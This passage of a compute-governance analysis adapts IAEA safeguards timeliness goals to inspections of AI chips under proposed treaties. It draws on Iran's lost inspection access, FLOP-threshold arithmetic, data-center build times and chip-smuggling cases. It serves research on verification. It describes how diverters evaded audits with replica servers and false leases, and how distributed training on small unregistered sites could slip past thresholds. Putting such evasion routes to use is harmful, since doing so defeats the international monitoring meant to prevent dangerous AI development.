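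Iran later began enriching to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it had an estimated 440.9 kg of this uranium on 13 June 2025, or about ten significant quantities at 25 kg of uranium-235 each. Inspectors had visited the enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. They had last verified the 60% stock "a few days before" 13 June, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025).

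Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States later joined in. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

On 30 July 2025, about seven weeks after the last check, the IAEA wrote to Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was overdue, according to its September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The goal gave the agency an objective date from which it could press for access without accusing Iran of diverting anything, but the agency could not force Iran to let inspectors in.

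Inspectors regained some access that autumn, but only to sites the strikes had not hit. By November, the IAEA was calling verification of the highly enriched uranium "long overdue". It had also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, camera footage and measurements that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count. To re-establish how much material there is, they would need to get a new report from Iran and check the material against it.

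In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran refused the agency's request to inspect the tunnels. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. In June the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) concluded that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

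The best guess is that much of Iran's 60% enriched uranium has not moved. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Isfahan held slightly more than 200 kg of it at the last inspection and that observers had seen no sign of its removal (Middle East Online, *UN nuclear chief warns Iran's 60% uranium likely untouched*). He called this a "best estimate" because inspectors could not check whether the agency's seals were still there (The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear chief*, 2026).

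By late 2026, more than seventeen months had passed since the agency last checked material that it should check every month. Since the February attacks, inspectors had reached only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). On 19 November, four Western governments were still pressing Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

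A shorter goal would have made little difference to any of this. Inspectors had been at two of the enrichment plants within three days of the first strikes, and then lost access. Iran's newest enrichment plant also shows that a quick schedule can achieve little alone. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

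A comparable loss of access to chips could do more damage. If Iran's uranium has stayed in the tunnels, inspectors can still measure it when they return, but a later count of chips would not show whether anyone had used them to train a model during the same seventeen months.

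## What amount of compute and what end point the clock should measure

A chip inspectorate that followed the IAEA's method would start by estimating a conversion time. For compute, this is the time from diverting chips to passing the agreed danger threshold, assuming all other preparations are complete. The danger threshold is the capability the agreement exists to prevent, or an amount of compute used as a proxy for it.

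The clock starts when chips leave their declared use, either when someone removes them from a data center or when an operator starts a forbidden computation on them in place. The right end point is less obvious. The IAEA stops its clock when the metal components of a bomb are finished, before the state has assembled them. An AI agreement could stop the clock when a model is finished, when enough copies of a model are running to do harm, or when a research programme ends.

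### How the end point changes the answer

Suppose a party diverts 10,000 H100s under an agreement that forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

- If the clock stops at a finished model, the conversion time is 29 days.
- If it stops at harm done by running copies, the answer depends on the harm. Say a cyberattack takes 1,000 copies working for two weeks, and each copy occupies eight chips. A party that already has suitable weights needs 14 days, and one that must train the model first needs 43.
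- If it stops when a research programme succeeds, the experiments count too. Say they take three times as much computing as the final run. The total is then 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 117 days, plus any time the chips stand idle while researchers think.

The figures for the cyberattack and the experiments are invented, but they show how much the time to reach different end points can vary with the same 10,000 chips. Inspectors who came every 30 days would have three chances to interrupt the research programme. But they could arrive a day too late to stop the training run, and more than two weeks too late to stop an attack that used existing weights.

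The number of chips also matters differently for running copies than for training. If an attack needed 10,000 copies at once, and each copy needed more than one chip, 10,000 chips would never be enough, however long the party kept them. This need for a minimum quantity makes running copies more similar to plutonium than training is.

A finished model is the best default end point. It corresponds to the IAEA's end point of metal components, since both come before the final steps of use. Once a model is finished, recovering the chips no longer reliably removes the danger, because the model's weights are easy to copy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes inspections that aim to find a forbidden run within a set period after it ends, 30 days in the worked examples. That may deter a developer who fears punishment, but it is too late to prevent the model from being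 made. The paper suggests that inspectors could catch a run in progress by looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the compute limit.

The default fails when a party already has the weights of a dangerous model, because the clock for a finished model has run out before any chip is diverted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The treaty focuses on preventing training, and the paper acknowledges that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, an agreement would also need more invasive controls on inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same gap in existing law, where none of the compute-threshold rules it compares attaches an obligation to inference.

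### From a stock to a rate

Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same amount next year as it is today, but a chip adds to its total with every second it runs. The time a training run takes is therefore

t = F / (N × r × u),

where F is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, r is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴, the figure Scher and colleagues use to define an H100-equivalent. With u at 0.4, a cluster of 1,000 performs 3.96 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

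| Training compute | 16 H100s | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 292 days | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 80 years | 8 years | 292 days | 58 days |

The shortest entries are arithmetic, not forecasts, because adding chips eventually stops making a real run faster. The longest are equally unrealistic, because nobody would wait 50 years for a result.

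The times in the table also depend on how fast the chips are assumed to run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, rather than the five in the table. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and 50% of peak performance, which they call realistic but optimistic. Together, these assumptions would make every time in the table 2.5 times shorter. An inspectorate as cautious as the IAEA should probably use the shorter times, with 10,000 chips passing 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days.

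The formula also changes how inspectors should think about protracted diversion, because a party that steals chips in batches can start computing with the first one, whereas a state that steals plutonium in small amounts has no bomb until it has collected enough. If a party steals 1,000 H100s at once and another 1,000 every 30 days, and adds each batch to the same run, it passes 10²⁵ FLOP about 118 days after the first theft. If it waited to start until it had 4,000 chips, it would need 163 days from the first theft.

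### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA can call 8 kg of plutonium significant without adding "for a month". For chips, the number means nothing until someone attaches a time to it. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest number of chips that can finish a run within a given time:

N = F / (r × u × t).

For 10²⁵ FLOP, this comes to about 9,700 H100s for 30 days, 3,200 for 90 days or 800 for a year. All three are the same significant quantity of computation, about 290,000 chip-days.

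Shavit uses the same relation to work out how many chips a violator must have used, assuming they run at full speed. At that speed, a run of almost 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 314 H100s for a year, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need ten.

Any number of chips could matter given enough time, so an agreement has to set a threshold on practical grounds. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would have to be in declared and monitored buildings. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the same team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a two-year run on 16 chips would be longer than any so far and might be detected, but acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small.

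The treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which covers any further training of models that predate the agreement. On the team's own assumptions about speed, the same 16 chips would pass this limit in 73 days, compared with two years for another forbidden activity. The time inspectors have can therefore depend on the activity as well as the cluster size.

An inspectorate could start from the inspection interval it can sustain and work out how many missing chips each count must be able to detect. If inspectors counted chips every 90 days and the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,200 missing H100s could finish a run of that size between two counts, so every count would have to detect a loss of 3,200 chips. A party that took only 800 would have to go undetected through about four counts, but each count would have to be accurate enough to detect the smaller loss.

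### The thresholds in four proposed agreements

Everything so far depends on F, and the proposed values for it differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical thresholds and four left them open. The four with thresholds include Scher and colleagues' treaty and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block large training runs by restricting access to chips. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes worldwide caps on both training and running AI.

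The thresholds below follow Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The last column applies the formula to 10,000 diverted H100s.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Limits on speed | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the prohibited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 3 days |
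| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, regulated above 10¹⁷ | 8 years |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, regulated above 10¹⁸ | 8 years |

The comparison simplifies two of the original papers. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example from regulatory proposals, where crossing the threshold triggers closer scrutiny, not a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the team may have intended the stricter reading.

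Aguirre's limits cover more than training. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to all the computing that goes into a model's output, including training, data preparation and running the model. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second limits how fast an AI system may compute while producing outputs. For a model running steadily, that is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Inspectors could check this speed even after a dangerous model existed.

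A limit on a cluster's speed, combined with a limit on total compute, sets a minimum time for reaching that total. If Miotti and colleagues' prohibition applies to a cluster's peak speed, the largest permitted cluster has about 10,000 H100s and would need at least 3.2 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Cochran wanted to limit the plutonium that states may hold for much the same reason. The minimum time would no longer hold if a party secretly linked several permitted clusters.

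These proposals use compute thresholds differently from existing law. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the main legal examples are the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, which required reports above 10²⁶. Neither prohibited a training run, so a developer in Europe may lawfully use an amount of compute that a treaty would forbid.

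### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Most people worried about AI care about what a model can do, and an agreement could in principle limit that directly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain level of offensive cyber capability on an objective benchmark. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities, but points out that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. Developers can estimate the training compute before they start, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the estimate.

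In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider training compute the most suitable metric available for identifying general-purpose models that need oversight and further scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability and risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. A more basic reason to use compute for a timeliness goal is that an inspectorate can divide the FLOP required by the speed of the missing chips to calculate how long they would need, which it cannot do with a score on a hacking test.

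The correlation is loose, however. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from an AI developer, cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Better data and algorithms can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways around a compute limit: distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs; fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model; and splitting a run between sites that report separately. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers divided: some support compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

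Careful accounting can address some of these objections. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a distilled model's total compute includes the training of the larger model it learned from, and a fine-tuned model's total includes the original training. Inspectors could also account for a run split between sites by adding up all the compute that went into the model. But they need to know how a model was trained to apply these rules, and a party that trains in secret will not tell them.

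Regulators can also move the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower it when a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change it immediately in an emergency, but the treaty's governing council would have to approve the change for it to last more than 30 days.

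A harder problem is that nobody knows the right number. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium comes from an estimate of what a bomb requires, made after several states had built bombs. No such experience supports 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the same treaty, calls many of its numbers guesses. The team chose 10²⁴ as a precaution. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and the team did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

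An error in F causes a proportional error in the deadline. If an agreement sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP but the danger begins at 10²⁴, 10,000 diverted H100s become dangerous in 3 days, and inspectors who thought they had 29 will come too late. If the danger begins above the limit, they will come more often than necessary, which costs money and annoys operators. Inspecting too late is the worse mistake, which favours a low figure for planning inspections, even if negotiators choose a higher one for what they prohibit.

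### What "everything else is ready" means for chips

Most of the IAEA's assumptions about a state's preparations have a fairly natural counterpart for chips.

| For nuclear material | For chips |
|---|---|
| The plants for conversion and manufacture exist | A building with power, cooling and network cabling exists |
| Workers have tested the processes with substitute materials | Engineers have tested the training software on smaller runs |
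| The state has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb | The party has collected its data and built the tools for using the model |
| The estimate excludes transport to the plant | The estimate excludes moving the chips |
| The estimate excludes assembly and later steps | The estimate excludes releasing or using the model |

What remains is installing and testing the diverted chips, and then the training run. The formula covers only the run.

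Research is hard to classify as either preparation or part of the conversion time. Engineers can design much of a bomb without the plutonium, but AI researchers need chips to find out whether an idea works. The consistent rule would be to treat an experiment as preparation if it fits on chips the party may lawfully use, and to add its duration to the conversion time if it needs the diverted ones. If an agreement permits more computing, inspectors must assume that a party has already finished more of the research.

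Lawful training can count as preparation too. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could openly train a model to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then continue on diverted chips. F would be only the remaining 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 H100s would need 29 days instead of the 292 for the full 10²⁷. Similarly, when a state starts from reactor fuel, much of the enrichment work is already done.

In the extreme case, a developer who stopped just short of the limit would have a conversion time of minutes. Crossing the limit would be a violation but hardly a sudden danger, since a model just above the limit is much like one just below it. Shavit argues that a model's performance improves at best logarithmically with compute, so failing to detect a training run of less than twice the limit may not matter much. An inspectorate could therefore stop its clock at twice the limit. The developer in the example would then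 have 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP left to do, which would take 100,000 H100s about 320 days. This end point would be reasonable only if the negotiators had set the limit well below the level they feared.

The IAEA's assumption greatly overstated Iraq's speed in 1990, but it would be nearly accurate for an established AI developer. Such a developer already has its chips in a powered building, connected to a working network, and has staff whose job is to train models.

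## Installing diverted chips in a working cluster

The formula for training time assumes the chips are already running. To run them in another building, someone first has to remove them, transport them, supply power and cooling, connect them and get them working together. An operator who misuses chips in their declared building skips these steps. If the chips are moved, the delay depends mainly on whether a suitable building is ready.

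### Removal and transport

Chips are easiest to divert before they are installed. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that sum would buy 15,000 chips, but it also covers the rest of each server, so 10,000 is a safer guess.

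If the allegation is right, a few weeks are enough to move a dangerous number of chips across borders. As in the nuclear method, those weeks would not count towards the conversion time.

### From the first rack to the first training run

The best-known fast build is Colossus, a cluster in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in 2024 to train its Grok models. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, announced that the facility and its 100,000-chip computer took 122 days to build. It also said that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers reached the data center floor, which would matter more to an inspectorate.

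Those 19 days probably got only part of the cluster running. Converge Digest, a trade publication, quotes a 22 July 2024 post in which Musk announced that training had started, so the first rack would have arrived around 3 July. Musk mentioned 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI lists the site at 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. If these dates are right, the full cluster took about 61 days from the arrival of the first rack.

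These figures come largely from companies that wanted to look fast. Some of the dates conflict, though the 19-day figure does not depend on them. Counting 122 days back from 2 September gives a start in early May, but Fortune (2024) reported that xAI did not choose the site until June. May is more likely, because Cleanview, which tracks data centers and their power supplies, reports that the first mobile generators arrived four months before the site powered up in September. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that doubling the cluster took another 92 days, but its timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, 62 more than the two stages combined.

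Neither company gives a separate time for testing. Any large cluster has some faulty chips and bad cables, and the 19 days include whatever repairs xAI had to make before its first run. Technicians can make later repairs while the working machines train. A diverter could not return faulty chips to the supplier as a lawful buyer can, so it would have to take somewhat more chips than the run required, to have spares.

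Installation also limits how much time a diverter saves by taking more chips. Suppose 10,000 H100s all start work on day 19. They would need 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, finishing on day 48. With 100,000 chips the run would take only 3 days, but the chips would not all be ready at once. If their number grew steadily from zero on day 19 to 100,000 on day 61, they would reach the same total on about day 35, 13 days sooner than the 10,000 chips.

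### Building the hall

The first rack arrived about two months into the 122 days in Memphis, and xAI's second cluster there took longer. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the second project from 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse, and counts 119 chillers outside it by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. It compares these six months with the 15 months that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed for similar capacity.

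Some racks were in place by July, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first working cluster, of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, to around 19 October, more than seven months after the purchase. So even at xAI, going from the first racks to a working cluster could take much longer than 19 days when power and cooling were unfinished. The company had already saved time by using an existing building and installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

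Most projects take far longer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about two years for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and xAI says it was told to expect 24 months for the first Colossus. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely 2026) reports that building a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets and that the average wait for power is four years.

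Those waits would overstate the delay for a diverter with 10,000 H100s. The chips need perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts, a small fraction of what Abilene needs, and an existing data center might have that much to spare. It might still be unsuitable for the newest chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell processors draws over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while racks in ordinary data centers commonly draw about 10 kilowatts.

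When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to cover interior work, racks and networking. The 19 days at Colossus cover less of this work, because they start when the floor was ready for racks.

| Step | Fast documented case | Ordinary case | Part of the conversion time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the chips | About three weeks for $510 million of servers (alleged) | – | No |
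| Building, power and cooling | About two months before the first rack (Colossus) | 18–24 months for the shell, often longer for power | No |
| Racks and network, to first training | 19 days (Colossus) | Up to 150 days, including interior work | Yes, except the interior work |
| Further testing and growth to full size | About six weeks for 100,000 chips (Colossus) | – | Yes |

### Which case to plan for

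An inspectorate should assume that a data hall is ready to receive diverted chips. The IAEA assumes ready facilities because a state could build them in advance. That reason is even stronger for chips, because a powered hall with empty floor space is a normal stage in building a data center, while a hidden plutonium plant has few innocent explanations. An owner can also make room in a working hall by retiring older chips.

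Keeping a hall ready would not be especially expensive for a government that could afford to lose the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion goes on everything except the computing equipment. At that rate, a hall for 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million, while the chips alone would cost $340 million at their release price.

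Some parties, however, have no such hall. A country with no large data centers would need at least two months to prepare one, going by the fastest case on record, and probably much longer. An inspectorate could allow such a country a longer interval between inspections, as the IAEA does for some states, but to justify this, inspectors would have to be confident that they could find hidden sites.

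Until then, one to three weeks is a reasonable planning range for installing 10,000 chips in a ready hall. Colossus supports the three-week figure. The one-week figure is a guess that a diverter could work faster by laying the cables and testing the network in advance, and because it would be installing a tenth as many chips as Colossus.

With the faster arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days, so a 19-day installation would take up more than half of the 31 days from delivery to finished model. If the operator diverts chips that are already installed, it needs only the 12 days of training.

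### How long smuggled chips stayed missing

The Super Micro case gives some idea of how long a large diversion can go unnoticed today. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, but much of the account remains an allegation because one of the other two defendants, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and the other is still at large.

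For the servers that left in the spring of 2025, the sequence was as follows:

- **Late April to mid-May 2025:** the $510 million worth of servers went to China.
- **August 2025:** Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the machines on display were non-working replicas.
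- **December 2025:** the Commerce Department inspected the buyer's stock. Prosecutors allege that the contractor and a broker prepared some of the same replicas for that visit.
- **March 2026:** prosecutors announced the charges, ten months after the last of these shipments.

The loss went unnoticed for at most ten months, since investigators must have known about it before they filed charges. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes earlier suspicion at the manufacturer, whose compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits as the buyer's orders grew. Two of the defendants allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

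Even the August audit would have come too late to prevent a training run. Suppose the servers held 10,000 H100-equivalents and all reached one ready hall in China by the end of May. Installation would have taken 19 days and the run another 29, so training would have finished in mid-July. There is no evidence that anyone used the servers for such a run, and they reportedly went to more than one customer. But an inspectorate that relied on quarterly audits could have missed everything from the diversion to the end of the run, even with honest auditors and no replicas.

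The audit did raise the useful question of where the buyer was running all these servers. Prosecutors say the defendants helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space. Leaving expensive servers in a warehouse for months is itself suspicious, because a legitimate buyer has a strong reason to switch them on. Remote checks that estimate a chip's location from its response time are little help at this stage, because they offer limited visibility during shipping and storage (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

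Other cases show less about timing. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and allege that 74 of the servers reached China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be nearly 600 chips, too few to train a large model quickly but far more than the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring would begin under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty.

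A treaty inspectorate would probably detect diversion faster than export enforcers have in known smuggling cases. Those enforcers have no register of every chip and no fixed schedule of visits, and Avellar describes the Commerce Department bureau responsible as having a small budget and outdated technology. But the known cases are the ones that investigators eventually solved, so they don't show how long undiscovered diversions last.

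### Training across many small sites

A party without a ready hall might try to spread a training run over many small sites, but communication between them would be an obstacle. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model work on different data and combine their corrections after every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate that for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, each copy would have to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes per step. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, this exchange would take about three hours, compared with the ten seconds they take as typical for a step, so training would be roughly a thousand times slower.

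Researchers have developed methods that need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange compressed updates. One such run trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, as about 20 linked copies. Its performance is reportedly close to that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is well behind the current frontier, and a frontier run would need far more copies. No one has published a comparison with the same model trained in a single cluster, so it is unclear how much computing the method wasted.

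Connection speed gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a model with a trillion weights used the same degree of compression, and each site computed for five minutes between exchanges. Each update would be about 27 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, sending it would take just under four minutes, and the run would last about 1.7 times as long as in a single cluster, so a 29-day run would take 50 days. At 10 megabytes per second, sending it would take 46 minutes, and the run would last ten times as long, so the same 29-day run would take more than nine months. These estimates don't include any loss in how well the model learns.

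This possibility exposed a gap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. The treaty already forbade linking small sites for training, but sites with the computing power of 16 H100s or less did not have to register, so inspectors might never have looked at them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of networks of small sites that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

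In response, MIRI extended its definition of a cluster that must register to include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total in 16 H100s. Some chips have more memory for their speed than an H100, so a site could previously hold many of them without reaching the limit on computing power. In the simulation, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware costs nearly twice as much under the new rule and takes five times as many sites.

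MIRI's summary doesn't estimate the extra time, but more sites mean more installation work. The network it describes would have tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would visit each one. As a hypothetical example, 50 crews each finishing one site a day would need 40 days for 2,000 sites and 200 days for 10,000. Training could start before the last site was ready, but most of the computing power would arrive late.

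For a party without a hall, spreading the chips out could be faster than building one, since even the quickest construction on record took about two months before the first rack arrived. Inspectors therefore could not assume that a country with no large hall was many months away from a finished model. Using an existing hall would still be faster, so the timeliness goal should be based on that route wherever inspectors cannot rule out such a hall.

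## How long a training run takes and how far it can be shortened

Once the diverted chips are working together, the training run takes up most of the remaining time. Doubling the number of chips halves the length of the run, as the chips-and-time formula assumes, but only up to a point. Published run lengths do not show where that point is, because developers rarely train as fast as they could.

### How long developers train

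Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about two months to train on around 16,000 chips, and that training runs rarely last more than six months.

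The leading laboratories now publish little about their training, so the most recent figures come from other developers. In November 2026, Reflection introduced Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the first stage of training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips and used 23.8 trillion tokens. This stage used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, which is more than three times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days for a much smaller run of 5.5 × 10²² FLOP on up to 512 older A100 chips.

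Both runs achieved about 21% of their chips' peak speed, roughly half the 40% assumed in the earlier examples. At 21%, 10,000 H100s would need 56 days instead of 29 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why developers stop after a few months

There is an economic argument that runs should not last much longer than this. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. If it starts early, it gets more months of computing, but on worse chips and with worse algorithms. When progress compounds at a rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends at the deadline achieves an amount proportional to

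*L* × e^(−*gL*),

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*.

Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. These rates make *g* about 1.4 per year, so the best length for a training run is 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2), down from the 2022 estimate of 14 to 15 months. Each month a developer waits to start makes the remaining months about 12% more productive. Starting a month late with the same end date therefore helps a developer planning a 12-month run, because 11 better months are worth 12.4 of the original ones, but hurts one planning a 6-month run, because 5 better months are worth only 5.6. If training times keep growing at 1.4 times a year, they will reach that best length around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

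Records of 95 training runs from before mid-2023 are consistent with the ceiling, since the longest lasted six months, but they give less support to the reasoning behind it. The chips were on average two and a half years old, which is odd if developers time their runs to get the best hardware. New chips also come out only every year or two, so a developer who waits a few weeks usually gains nothing, and one who buys early can keep using the chips after the run. In practice, developers seem mostly to weigh how much the model is still improving against the disadvantages of releasing it late. Epoch AI acknowledges that its analysis assumes smooth progress, but does not expect the jumps between chip generations to change the result much.

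The ceiling applies to a developer racing against others. If a treaty slowed progress, a developer would have less reason to end a run. With no algorithmic progress and chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 3.3 years, so a patient violator might run a small number of chips for a long time. A timeliness goal, however, has to allow for a violator who is willing to waste chips and electricity to finish before the next inspection.

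### One step after another

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and update the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights, so chips can divide the work within a step but cannot work on successive steps at the same time.

A training run on 15 trillion tokens, with 16 million tokens in each batch, has 937,500 steps and takes 54 days at 5 seconds per step. These values are realistic. Beam's run had about 473,000 steps of 50 million tokens each, averaging 4 seconds per step.

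With twice as many chips, the developer could double the batch to 32 million tokens. Each chip would do the same work per step, so a step would still take 5 seconds, but the run would need half as many steps and take 27 days. Alternatively, the developer could keep the batch at 16 million tokens and spread it over twice as many chips, bringing each step closer to 2.5 seconds.

Larger batches can make training much faster. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which Goyal and colleagues trained an image classifier with a batch 32 times larger, on 256 chips instead of 8. Training time fell from 29 hours to one, with no loss of accuracy.

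### The critical batch size

The gain from bigger batches eventually runs out. Each batch gives an estimate of how the weights should change. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over more data reduces the noise, but once the estimate is nearly exact, more data hardly improves it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out a theory of this turning point, now called the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use it in a form that amounts to

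tokens needed = fewest possible tokens × (1 + *B*/*C*)

steps needed = fewest possible steps × (1 + *C*/*B*),

where *B* is the batch size and *C* the critical batch size. When the two are equal, the run needs twice the fewest possible tokens and twice the fewest possible steps. From there, even an unlimited supply of chips could only halve the number of steps.

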